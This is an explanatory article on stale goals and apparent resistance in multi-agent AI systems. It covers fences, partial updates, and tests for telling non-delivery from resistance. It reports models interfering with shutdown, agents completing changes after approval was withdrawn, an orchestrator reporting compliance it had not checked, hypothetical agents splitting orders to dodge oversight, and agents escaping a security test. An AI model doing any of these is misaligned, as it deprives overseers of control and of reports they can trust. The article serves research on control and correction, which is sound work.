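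In one experiment, a revision arrived 1.1 seconds into the processing of a long prompt and left 90% of the text unchanged. Compared with aborting and starting over, stopping old work sooner cut the wait for the first new token by a median of 5.6%. Reusing stored results cut it by 10.3%, and doing both cut it by 17.1%. Many servers already cache results for shared text, and RETIRE's advantage over an abort with such a cache depends on whether the stored results are still in the cache. When they were and the new request arrived immediately, RETIRE was within about 2% of the abort with a cache. When other work had pushed them out, RETIRE produced the first new token up to 6.9 times faster.

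RETIRE's benefit was clearest when the goal changed repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues replayed the timing of the busiest two minutes from a month of coding-agent records, with 24 interruptions across three tasks. They used artificial prompts that shared no text, so reuse did not affect the results. With ordinary aborts, old executions accumulated, the system sent 40,499 outdated tokens, and only three of nine final versions produced any output. With RETIRE, the system sent no outdated tokens, and all nine final versions produced output. When nobody interrupted, RETIRE's checks slowed text generation by about 1%.

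Reusing results for shared text does not carry over the old goal, since the new version produced the same output as a clean run from the same context. But RETIRE doesn't clean that context, so if the agent software leaves "announce an 8% price rise" in it, the model will still process those words. RETIRE also leaves external actions to the agent software. It can block an outdated request to send an email before the request leaves the server, but once the mail tool has the request, another safeguard has to stop it.

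### Old work that is still right

An epoch shows only that work is old, and old work may still be correct. Suppose the price rise is still on and the person only adds "mention the new support line". Raising the epoch rightly holds the queued emails, but it also makes the billing gateway reject fee changes that are still correct. If sorting the old tasks takes four minutes, billing stops for that long, which could matter just before invoices go out. If the person only asked for the billing to be done first, raising the epoch would be worse, because it would halt everything although no task was wrong.

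Finer epochs would reduce this problem. The system could keep separate epoch numbers for the price, the wording and the recipients, and each gateway could check only those that affect its work. But as with PlanFence's links, a missing dependency would let stale work through, whereas a single epoch tends to block too much. Most systems would probably need one epoch for replacing the whole goal and narrower ones for common adjustments.

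*Cordon* (2026), a preprint about agents that use tools, sets a more direct standard, under which an effect may go ahead only if it fits the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy at the moment it takes effect. This rule would allow an old fee change that the new goal still needs and block a new one based on a misunderstanding. But something has to judge the fit, and *Cordon* notes that a checker can't decide reliably if a permitted history and a forbidden one look the same in the information it has. For example, a mail gateway that receives only "Your plan renews at $54" can't determine whether $54 is the customer's normal fee or the cancelled rise.

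The two checks can work together. For a payment or a mass email, it is sensible to refuse anything with an old epoch until someone has reviewed it, because a delay usually does less harm than a mistake. For a draft that stays inside the company, an old epoch could trigger a review while the work continues.

### Effects that got through, and effects that bypass the fence

Fences can't recall the 85 emails already sent. Zhu and Wang treat compensation, such as sending a correction, as separate work with its own authorization. Their receipts would cover the five emails sent after the goal changed but before the fence was in place, but not those sent before the change. The orchestrator therefore also needs the mail gateway's ordinary log to find all 85 customers. The corrections and restored fees must carry epoch 2, or the fences will block them too.

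The order matters here too. If the orchestrator restores all the fees while the ten changes are still on their way to the payment company, those changes can arrive afterward and raise the fees again. The orchestrator should settle the open handoffs first, or at least check the ten accounts again once the company replies.

The procedure depends on every effect passing through a fence. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* places the fence at the last trusted boundary before the effect, because a check in the task database can't stop a worker that has already collected its task. That boundary can still return the results of old work. For example, if a mail worker loses its connection and then queries the status of an email it sent under epoch 1, the gateway can return the recorded result, but it must refuse to send anything new under that epoch.

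An outside mail supplier probably won't check a customer's epochs. The company can put its own gateway in front of the supplier and keep the supplier's password there, so that no subagent can send mail directly. A subagent could still bypass the gateway if it had a separate login or a browser already signed in to the supplier's website. The gateway also couldn't stop a batch of 50 emails that it had passed on before the change and that the supplier still held in a queue. The company would have to ask the supplier to cancel them and wait for evidence of what it had sent.

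## Why a partial update can look like resistance

A partial update changes some copies of the goal and misses others. Copies that nobody has listed, such as those in emails held by an outside supplier, are easy to overlook. Parts of the system with the new goal then work alongside parts with the old one, and a person who sees only the results may conclude that the system accepted the instruction and then worked against it.

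### One day in the price-rise system

Suppose the price-rise system has no epochs or fences. Its mail software pauses the queue whenever a message arrives, so no more false notices go out after the person calls off the rise at 10:00. The billing subagent is raising ten fees a minute from $50 to $54. The orchestrator has also scheduled a daily job for 18:00, which reads the fee from the saved plan and changes any account with a different fee to match.

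| Time | Event | Fees at $54 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:00 | The person calls off the rise and asks for a renewal reminder | 40 |
| 10:04 | The orchestrator reads the message and rewrites the emails, but sends nothing to the billing subagent | 80 |
| 10:05 | The mail worker starts sending reminders, 20 a minute | 90 |
| 10:25 | The last of 400 reminders goes out, and the orchestrator reports: "I have called off the price rise and reminded every customer" | 290 |
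| 10:36 | The billing subagent finishes | 400 |
| 10:45 | The person notices the higher fees and restores them all | 0 |
| 18:00 | The scheduled job finds 400 accounts that differ from the saved plan and raises their fees | 400 |

All 400 reminders are accurate, including the 80 that also correct the earlier notice. If invoices go out that night, customers will pay $1,600 too much (400 × $4).

The billing subagent was following its task message, and the scheduled job was following a plan that nobody had changed. Neither had any information about the person's message. To the person, however, the system seems to have promised to comply, raised the fees anyway, and then waited seven hours before undoing the correction.

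### The old goal returns after a pause

The afternoon was quiet because a copy of the old goal was waiting for a timer. A copy like this has no visible effect until something triggers it, so the person may think the correction worked. If the job had run weekly, the quiet could have lasted seven days. Old work can also return after a retry or restart, or when another agent saves a deleted note again.

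Resuming a paused run can also be a trigger, because LangGraph restarts the interrupted step. In Khan's random workflows, actions in finished steps did not happen twice. CrewAI's replay feature goes further and reruns every later task, according to *Airlock* (2026), a preprint on containing failures in multi-agent systems. Someone who replayed the price-rise job to fix an early step could therefore rerun the fee changes too.

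### A correction undone by a part with the old target

An agent told to "send this email" is finished once the email has gone, but one told to "keep every fee at the planned amount" never finishes, because it has to repeatedly compare the current state with a target and remove any difference.

If the person had left the fees at $54, the 18:00 job would have changed nothing. Restoring them to $50 created the 400 differences the job acted on. The system therefore seems to react to the correction, which looks more deliberate than old work carrying on.

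Wikipedia's editors had this problem with bots, programs that edit pages automatically. Some bots maintained links between versions of an article in different languages. Wikimedia Commons is Wikipedia's sister site for images and other media. Its help page *Help:Interlanguage links* explains that if Commons linked to page A and A linked to page B, a bot would add a link from Commons to B. If someone deleted a wrong link on one site but the error remained on another, the bot would copy it back. The page advises against fighting the bots over such a link, because "they won't understand and will always add the link back in".

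It suggests leaving the link in place but putting it inside comment marks, so that bots don't add it again. A bot cannot distinguish a deleted link from one that nobody has added yet, but the comment marks show that somebody removed the link on purpose. In the price-rise case, nothing shows that a $50 fee is intentional, so the person has to change the figure in the plan, cancel the job, or mark the accounts as deliberately different.

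### Reports of compliance while old work continues

The orchestrator had checked only its own work. Its 10:25 report was correct about the emails but wrong about the billing system, where 290 customers already had the higher fee.

Agent software can similarly give incomplete information. In Khan's tests of Temporal, the log recorded that a task had completed after its deadline, but the caller had received only a timeout notice.

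Users do report such failures. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a preprint by Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), classifies 944 problem reports from 21 projects. One category is work that continues after a valid stopping condition, and one user complained that "termination on the receiving agent doesn't terminate the program". Another 36 reports involved state inconsistency, which includes agents working from different versions of the same information. These counts don't measure how often the problems occur in use.

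A program's report can also describe what the program was supposed to do rather than what it did. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) describes a bot, CyberBot II, that added archived copies to references with dead links. A bug made it remove part of the reference instead, but its edit summary still read "Rescuing 1 sources" because the developer had programmed the summary to describe the intended task.

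A language model writes a new report each time, but it may still describe the intended result if its context contains no evidence of the actual one. A more useful report at 10:25 would have been "I have replaced the emails. I have not checked billing or scheduled jobs."

### Two parts that reverse each other's changes

Suppose the person now asks the orchestrator to keep the fees at $50, and it schedules a daily job for 09:00. The old job still runs at 18:00. Together they make 800 changes a day, and the fees are wrong for 15 hours a day. Each job's log shows that it corrected 400 fees.

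Geiger and Halfaker found a close match on Wikipedia. In August 2009, editors decided to rename the category for Super NES games. An administrator instructed one bot, Cydebot, to move the articles to the new name, but forgot to update the page that another bot, RussBot, relied on. RussBot moved the articles back, and Cydebot moved them again. The conflict was short because RussBot's developer was watching the bot closely. Two other bots, which had incompatible rules for formatting links, reversed each other's edits 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012 before anyone noticed.

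Such conflicts were a small part of what the bots did. Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017), in *Even good bots fight*, counted how often bots undid each other's edits and concluded that some fights lasted for years. Geiger and Halfaker later looked at why the bots made the edits. Of 244,793 reversals in English Wikipedia articles, 93.2% drew no reversal in return, and the fights they identified made up only 1.39%. Most of the rest was routine maintenance, such as updating links after people had renamed a page. Geiger and Halfaker's reading is more convincing because it uses the reasons for the edits as well as the counts. A log full of reversals is therefore weak evidence of conflict in an agent system, since a correct response to a new goal often involves undoing earlier work.

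Most of the disagreement that Tsvetkova and colleagues found involved links between language versions. They believe it ended after 2013, when many versions began taking these links from a shared database, Wikidata. The two billing jobs would also stop reversing each other if both read the correct fee from the same record.

Agents built on language models might also work around each other's restrictions. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which an inventory agent tries to keep products in stock and a finance agent tries to save cash. The finance agent delays the inventory agent's orders, so the inventory agent marks them all as critical. The finance agent then requires the finance chief's approval for orders over $10,000, and the inventory agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. An observer could easily think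 the inventory agent was evading human oversight. These agents have conflicting goals from the start, but a partial update could produce the same conflict by giving a new goal to only one of them.

There is some evidence that real agents interfere with each other. *CoAgent* (2026), a preprint on concurrent agents, cites an audit of over 200 multi-agent runs that attributed more than a third of failures to misalignment between agents. That category includes agents unknowingly changing the same resource as each other, but it is much broader than outdated goals.

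### The chance of a complete update

Even a fairly reliable update will often miss at least one copy of a goal when a system has many. If the system updates each of n copies independently with probability p, the chance that it updates all of them is pⁿ.

| Goal copies | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 0.74 |

These values of p are only illustrations. At p = 0.95, the system misses on average 0.5 copies out of 10, or 1.5 out of 30. To have a 95% chance of updating all 30, it would need a p of about 0.998.

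An update can also fail completely, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of a partial update is therefore

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ,

or about 0.40 for ten copies and 0.79 for thirty at p = 0.95. A complete failure would be easier to recognize, because the system would simply carry on as before. In a partial update, the parts that did change make it look as though the whole system received the message.

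### Copies that fail together

The formula assumes that failures are independent, but goal copies often share a cause of failure. For the 326 copies in the original price-rise example, it gives a chance of about 1 in 18 million that every copy is updated at p = 0.95. That is far too pessimistic, because one operation can deal with all 320 queued emails. The system needs only about seven updates: one each for the orchestrator's context, the queue, the memory note and the plan, and three for the subagents. The chance that all seven succeed is 0.95⁷, or about 0.70.

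If a single message updates ten copies together, either all ten change, with probability 0.95, or none do, so a partial update is impossible. At the other extreme, if the system never misses more than one of the ten at a time, the chance of a complete update falls to 0.50. Each copy has a 95% chance of updating in both cases, so p alone does not determine the chance of a partial update.

Shared causes also make retrying less useful. If failures are independent, a second attempt reduces the chance of missing a given copy from 5% to 0.25% and raises the chance of updating all thirty from 21% to 93%. But if the first attempt failed because a login had expired or the list of subagents was incomplete, the second will probably fail for the same reason.

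Parts that appear to check each other may also share a cause. Geiger and Halfaker note that many of the bots that repaired Wikipedia's redirects ran exactly the same code, although different people operated them. An error in that code could affect all of them. In the price-rise system, the 18:00 job undid hundreds of successful changes by putting all 400 fees back to $54, because one figure in the plan had not been updated.

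### Knight Capital, August 2012

An incident at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, shows what a partial update can do in conventional software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published its findings on the incident in October 2013, and Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), Knight used eight servers to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. The servers still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't retest Power Peg afterward.

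In July 2012, Knight installed new trading code meant to replace Power Peg. It reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the code to the eighth server, and nobody checked the installation.

When trading opened on August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the same flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information didn't reach the servers that were sending orders.

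Knight's staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began running Power Peg too, which made the problem worse. The correction was also a partial update, because it restored the old code but not the old meaning of the flag.

Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million executions (completed trades) in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and $3.15 billion in stocks it had sold short (shares it owed but didn't own). It eventually lost more than $460 million. The press release announcing its $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013) describes the 4 million as orders, but the formal findings describe them as executions.

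Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the servers' software and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them.

The SEC found that a second person checking the installation could have noticed the missed server. It also criticized Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the servers with those coming in. Like a fence, such a control could stop the trades at the last moment without anyone first finding out which server was outdated. But it would check the number of orders rather than the version of the code that sent them.

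The case shows that missing one part can do great damage, and that a correction can make a system worse even if the system has no goal of resisting it. An operator could make a similar mistake with an agent system by restoring an old plan while newer messages are still in the queue.

The Knight incident is a single case that became known because of its cost, so it provides no evidence about how often AI agents fail this way. It also began with a faulty software installation, not with a person changing a goal. Knight's servers could only run fixed code, while an agent built on a language model can write new steps when something blocks its task. The same sequence of events in an agent system could therefore have a different cause, and it takes tests to identify it.

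## Telling a stale objective from resistance

Suppose that at 10:30, half an hour after calling off the price rise, the person finds the billing subagent still raising fees. There are three possible explanations:

- Non-delivery: the subagent never received the change.
- Failed application: it received the change, but its actions don't reflect it, or reflect only part of it.
- Resistance: it received the change, interpreted it correctly, and acted to keep the old goal going.

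"Resistance" here describes what an agent does with an instruction and doesn't imply feelings or a wish to survive. An agent might resist a change only because its training rewarded finishing tasks.

The visible signs of a partial update, such as an old goal that returns after a quiet afternoon, fit all three explanations. To separate them, someone has to look at things the person doesn't normally see:

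| | Non-delivery | Failed application | Resistance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The part's input | No trace of the change | Includes the change | Includes the change |
| Its next actions | The same as before | Old work, or a mix of old and new | Old work, perhaps with steps that protect it |
| After a clear, direct message | It switches at the next opportunity | It improves, though perhaps not fully | It continues, or only appears to stop |
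| With the two goals swapped | It continues whichever goal came first | Much the same | It may cling to only one of the goals |

Parts of one system can keep pursuing an old goal for different reasons. In the price-rise case, the orchestrator read the message but failed to apply it. It told the billing subagent nothing, so the subagent never received the change.

In a common case between failed application and resistance, a model interprets a change correctly but follows another human instruction that it ranks higher, such as an old goal in the system prompt. To the person who asked for the change, this looks like resistance. If the model follows the change once somebody states which instruction has priority, the problem was an unresolved conflict between instructions, which is closer to failed application.

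### Checking the input and delivering the change

Four tests can help separate the explanations. They are based on the predictions above, not on an established method, and their error rates are unknown. It makes sense to pause or fence the billing work before running them, because the subagent raises ten more fees every minute.

The easiest test is to check whether the new goal was in the part's input. Agent software often logs the exact text it sends to the model, and the relevant entry is the last one before the action in question. A message in the orchestrator's context, or a "delivered" mark in a chat window, doesn't mean the billing subagent received it. For a part with no model, such as the mail worker, the input is whatever record it reads before each job.

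This test can be misleading. The log may show that the change arrived at 10:04, but the agent may have committed to the action at 10:03. Compression may also have removed the message from the context by 10:30. Or the change may be worded in a way the subagent doesn't understand. A missing message doesn't prove that the agent had no way to find out, because an agent that avoided checking for changes would leave the same log as one that nobody told.

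The next test is to send the change directly to the part and watch its next actions. The message should say what to stop, what to do instead, what takes priority and what to do about finished work. The actions matter more than the reply, since an agent can acknowledge a change and still not apply it. It is reasonable to watch about ten actions, because most of the adaptation in the web-browsing tests described earlier happened within that span. If the part keeps pursuing the old objective, the tester can give the same final instruction to a fresh copy with no history. If the fresh copy does the right thing, the accumulated context is probably the problem.

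A direct message is also clearer, newer and more emphatic than whatever the part had before, so a switch alone doesn't show whether the part had lacked the change or had failed to apply it. The input check should therefore come first. An agent that resists only when unobserved might also comply with such an unusual message. Sending a later change through the normal route would give some evidence of whether the agent is resisting in this way.

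### Agents told and not told that an approval had ended

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares agents that received an update with agents that didn't. The update concerned withdrawn permission rather than a new goal. The system prompt let an agent make a change only while its approval, and the conditions behind that approval, still held.

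The agents worked through 18 synthetic tasks on local services. After an agent's first preparation step or write, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something the approval depended on. In the silent condition, the agent received no signal. In the notice condition, the agent received a factual notice with the result of the preparation step. In the status condition, the agent had a tool for checking the approval at any time. Each task ran with two different changes, giving 36 runs per model in each condition. A separate program used the services' records, rather than the agent's account, to decide whether each change the agent completed was still authorized.

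The table shows the number of runs out of 36 that ended in an unauthorized change, when nothing else blocked it.

| Model | Silent | Notice | Status tool | Runs that used the tool after the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
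| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |

(Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's safeguards refused many of its requests as possible cyber misuse, so its results cover a selected subset of the tasks.)

For the three strongest models, a notice removed almost all of the unauthorized work, as expected if the cause was non-delivery. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures after a notice, it had sent the write together with the preparation step, before any notice could arrive, so those 12 don't show failed application or resistance. Santos-Grueiro therefore also compared pairs of runs that were identical up to the change and in which the notice came before any write. Unauthorized completions fell from 29 to 0 in Sonnet's 34 pairs, from 32 to 8 in Gemma's 32 and from 14 to 3 in Qwen's 22. In the remaining cases the agents had the notice in time, but the counts don't show why they ignored it.

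The high numbers in the silent condition result partly from the study's design. If the owner withdrew an approval and no tool could reveal it, any agent that finished its task counted as a failure. But the agents' ordinary tools could have revealed 14 of the 36 changes, and Sonnet still made an unauthorized change in 9 of those 14 cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 8. Sonnet also checked the status tool in only a third of its runs. Sending a change to each part is safer than leaving it for the part to look up.

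Ordinary measures of success would not have detected this. On three tasks from τ-bench, a public customer service benchmark, every model except Qwen still made the change in all three runs after a last-minute withdrawal, and the benchmark's scorer gave full marks each time. No model that saw a notice of the withdrawal made the change.

Another of Santos-Grueiro's experiments shows why a delivery test needs a control. Models had to choose between committing and aborting actions, and an explicit flag marked when a record was out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol committed only 4 of 215 flagged actions, but it also aborted all 54 valid ones, so the low count doesn't show that it could tell them apart. Qwen committed 207 of the 215 flagged actions and all 54 valid ones. Its choices hardly depended on the flag, so they are poor evidence that it understood the flag and defied it. In the price-rise case, the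 tester could mix in some billing work that the new goal still needs and see whether the subagent continues only that work.

These results probably overstate how well redirection works. The prompt included the rule that a withdrawn approval ends the work, whereas a billing subagent usually starts with no rule about changes. The agents also had no particular reason to resist, and each synthetic task ran only once per condition.

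### Acts that block or hide the change

The best evidence of resistance is an act whose only use is to defeat the change. Examples are deleting the message announcing the change before another part can read it, moving work on the old goal to a route the change doesn't cover, and reporting that work has stopped when the agent's context shows it hasn't. Such an act is stronger evidence if the agent had already described the change accurately.

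Ordinary software can act in ways that look like resistance. The 18:00 job undid the person's correction because its plan still listed the old fee. A mail worker that switches to a backup server when the main one fails will also switch when a fence blocks its email. One way to check is to replace the block with an ordinary fault that looks the same to the part, such as a server error. If the part responds the same way, it was probably reacting as it would to any obstacle.

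An agent may also take another route because somebody told it to. In coding tasks by Santos-Grueiro, a service refused to publish software to the live site after the owner had silently withdrawn approval. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet then published to a separate test site in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. The release instructions named the test site as the fallback, and that site had its own approval, but someone reading only the log might suspect evasion.

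An agent that hasn't blocked anything could still be resisting, by working slowly on the new goal or by waiting. Its written reasoning is worth reading, but may not accurately describe what caused its actions.

### Swapping the old and new goals

The last test checks whether persistence depends on what the goals are. The tester runs copies of the system in isolation, switching half from the price rise to the reminder and the other half from the reminder to the price rise. Both groups should do the same amount of work before the change and receive the change in the same way.

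Let p₁ be the share of runs that continue the price rise after the person replaces it, and p₂ the share that continue the reminder after the person replaces that. The difference p₁ − p₂ estimates the effect of the goal's content. If p₁ is 60% and p₂ is 55%, the agent mostly continues whatever it was doing. If p₁ is 60% and p₂ is 5%, something about the price rise makes it harder to drop. A couple of dozen runs in each direction would be enough to detect the large difference, but reliably detecting the small one would take about 1,500 in each.

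A system may persist longer with one goal than another without preferring it. For example, fee changes might run in a long script that can't read messages, while reminders go out one at a time. A model may also decline a new goal because of its safety training, which is resistance in the sense used here but possibly what its developer wanted.

Equal persistence doesn't rule out resistance either, because an agent that protected whichever goal it currently had would score the same in both directions. The swap can reveal attachment to a particular goal, but distinguishing a general tendency to defend goals from ordinary inertia requires the delivery test or evidence of blocking.

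### The shutdown experiments

The best-known evidence that models might resist human control in this way comes from Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior. Its experiments used an order to stop rather than a change of goal, but the models faced a similar conflict between a new instruction and an unfinished task. This account relies on *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), a philosopher's critical summary, and on a press report from ScienceAlert.

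Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade gave 13 models a series of math problems in an isolated environment. Partway through, the models read that their next request for a problem would shut the system down. Palisade counted a run as resistance if the model got past the shutdown and carried on with the problems. This definition includes such runs whatever their cause, so it is broader than the definition of resistance above.

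ScienceAlert reports that 8 of the 13 models interfered with the shutdown at least once when they had no instruction about how to respond to it. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 did so in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%. The rate fell to 2% only when the instruction said that shutdown came before literally everything else.

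Grok 4's rate of interference rose to 97% when the researchers moved the instruction to allow shutdown from the user's message to the system prompt, which should have had more authority. Most of the other models they tested also interfered more often after the move. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 always allowed the shutdown unless instructed not to.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a 2025 reply by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, argues that unclear instructions explain most of this. They rebuilt the environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each condition:

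| Condition | Runs in which the model complied at once |
| --- | --- |
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with a shutdown notice | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

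OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs under each of the last three conditions. If self-preservation were driving the behavior, the threat of replacement should have made it worse, and finishing the math problems shouldn't have made it disappear. (No failures in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.)

The 7% overstates the problem compared with Palisade's figures, because Google DeepMind counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including trying to submit answers early. Some runs failed because the model did nothing, apparently to accept the shutdown. The improved instructions therefore also told the model how to comply, so the rise from 84% to 100% can't be credited to the statement of priority alone.

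Of the three explanations, we can rule out non-delivery, because every model had the notice in its context. Gemini's written reasoning before it acted suggests an unsettled conflict. Whenever it failed to comply despite the advance instruction, it had written that it needed to finish its task or at least save its progress. In 89% of those runs, it also wrote that the notice might be part of the puzzle.

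A reader of the post objected that the instructions had been clear enough. The reader compared them to a teacher saying that someone may come to take your pen during a quiz and that you should let them, in which case you wouldn't hide the pen. A reply compared the setting to an escape room, where a voice announcing that the game will end might well be part of the game. The escape room seems the better comparison for Gemini, given what it wrote. The better comparison is harder to judge for Grok 4, which Google DeepMind didn't test.

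Palisade's follow-up work had also tried clearer wording, and some resistance remained. Google DeepMind tested Palisade's wording in its own environment and confirmed that it worked less well. The two groups largely agree about the mechanism, since Palisade's researchers suggested a drive to complete the task and Palisade doesn't claim to have found a survival drive. Its spokesperson Petr Lebedev told ScienceAlert that a robot sent for coffee looks both ways at the road because an accident would prevent it from bringing the coffee. Lebedev objects that a safe system should stop when a person asks, even if its task is unfinished.

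Thorstad adds that the experiment covers one task, that nothing harmful depended on it, and that the problem is largely limited to one model. The last point is fair for runs in which the models had permission to shut down, but less so for runs without it, where most of the models interfered at least once. He is asking whether the results support fears of an existential catastrophe, which requires much stronger evidence than asking whether a billing job will stop.

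These models date from 2025 or earlier. The nearest evidence on 2026 models comes from Santos-Grueiro's approval study. The strongest models in that study nearly always respected a timely notice, but it didn't involve a shutdown.

An observer who saw only the 7% would probably have concluded that it was resistance. A few sentences of clearer instruction removed the apparent resistance, so anyone who suspects a redirected agent of resisting should first try stating the priority.

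### Whether the cause matters

Some writers argue that a system should be judged by whether people can correct it, regardless of why a correction fails. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about defense in Eurasia Review, proposes that control has failed when the people responsible can't prevent, interrupt or contain serious unauthorized actions in the time available. This test doesn't require proof that the system intended to disobey. In the piece's example, a logistics system's main interface acknowledges an order to stop while a delegated agent keeps redirecting shipments through another service.

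Researchers who studied models protecting other models from shutdown take a similar view, writing that "the mechanism may matter less than the outcome" (quoted in SOFX's *AI models secretly schemed to prevent each other from being shut down*). In the price-rise case, customers pay $4 too much whether the cause is a stale objective or resistance.

A commenter on the DeepMind post made a more theoretical argument. Almost any task is easier to finish if nobody shuts the agent down, so an agent could reason from scratch in each session that it should avoid shutdown, without any lasting drive to do so. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. On this view, the math experiment is a small example of the reasoning people fear, and clearer instructions fix only the cases somebody has foreseen.

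Others hold that the remedy depends on the cause. Google DeepMind separates accidents, in which ambiguous instructions lead to harm nobody intended, from misalignment, in which a model pursues its own agenda. Another commenter thought the crucial question was whether a goal comes from the instructions or stays with the model across contexts. If it comes from the instructions, a developer can write a rule that overrides it. The two commenters were really disagreeing about whether such rules will still work on future models with much more training on long tasks, which a test on today's models can't settle.

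For a redirected system, the remedies differ a good deal:

| Cause | What should help | What probably won't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-delivery | Find the missed goal copy and deliver the change | Replacing the model, which would receive the same stale task |
| Failed application | Restate the whole goal, or start a fresh context with a record of finished work | Sending the same message again |
| Resistance | Remove the agent's access, keep its logs and stop relying on its reports | Yet another clarification |

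Operators should decide whether the system may keep acting based on the outcome, so they should block the billing work before diagnosing the problem. They need to know the cause to choose the right repair. If a forgotten timer was responsible, replacing the model because it seemed resistant would be a mistake, since the timer would fire under the next model too.

The cause also affects how organizations classify what happened. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, three US agencies (NIST, the NSA and CISA) published voluntary practices that define a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches limits on its task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or an adversary. Acting on a stale objective may not meet this definition, because an operator did direct the billing subagent to raise the fees before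 withdrawing the instruction. A company recording control incidents would have to decide whether a withdrawn instruction still counts as direction.

### Stand-down drills

Before an emergency, an organization can test whether its agents will stop when told to. An unsigned article, Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, proposes a stand-down drill in which the organization orders its agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer access any systems and are no longer doing anything. Agents would get no access to real systems until the organization was sure they would obey.

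According to the article, agents must be tested as a team. Its example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI says these were research systems with reduced safeguards, so the incident doesn't show how ordinary products behave. But testing those agents one at a time could have missed what they did together.

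Some anecdotal evidence supports drills. Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI is reshaping enterprise resiliency* reports that several heads of security tested a kill switch and found that some AI services couldn't stop immediately and needed a series of isolation steps. Work already sent elsewhere can continue after a stop, so a drill that involves payments should check the bank's records as well as the agent's status display.

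To test redirection, the organization could plant old tasks in the queue, a timer, the memory store and a running subagent, then change the goal partway through a practice job. It could also add some tasks that the new goal still needs. The drill would measure how much old work took effect after the change and how much useful work the system wrongly dropped. A stand-down drill doesn't test redirection, because it gives every part the same order.

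Drills are better at finding missed copies than at finding resistance, because an agent may behave differently if its context suggests a test, as Gemini's reasoning did in the shutdown experiment. A few successes also prove little, since a system that passes ten independent drills could still fail about a quarter of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). A drill also has to run longer than the longest timer in the system. If a weekly job runs on Fridays, the agents can pass an hour-long drill on Monday and go back to raising fees when the job runs.
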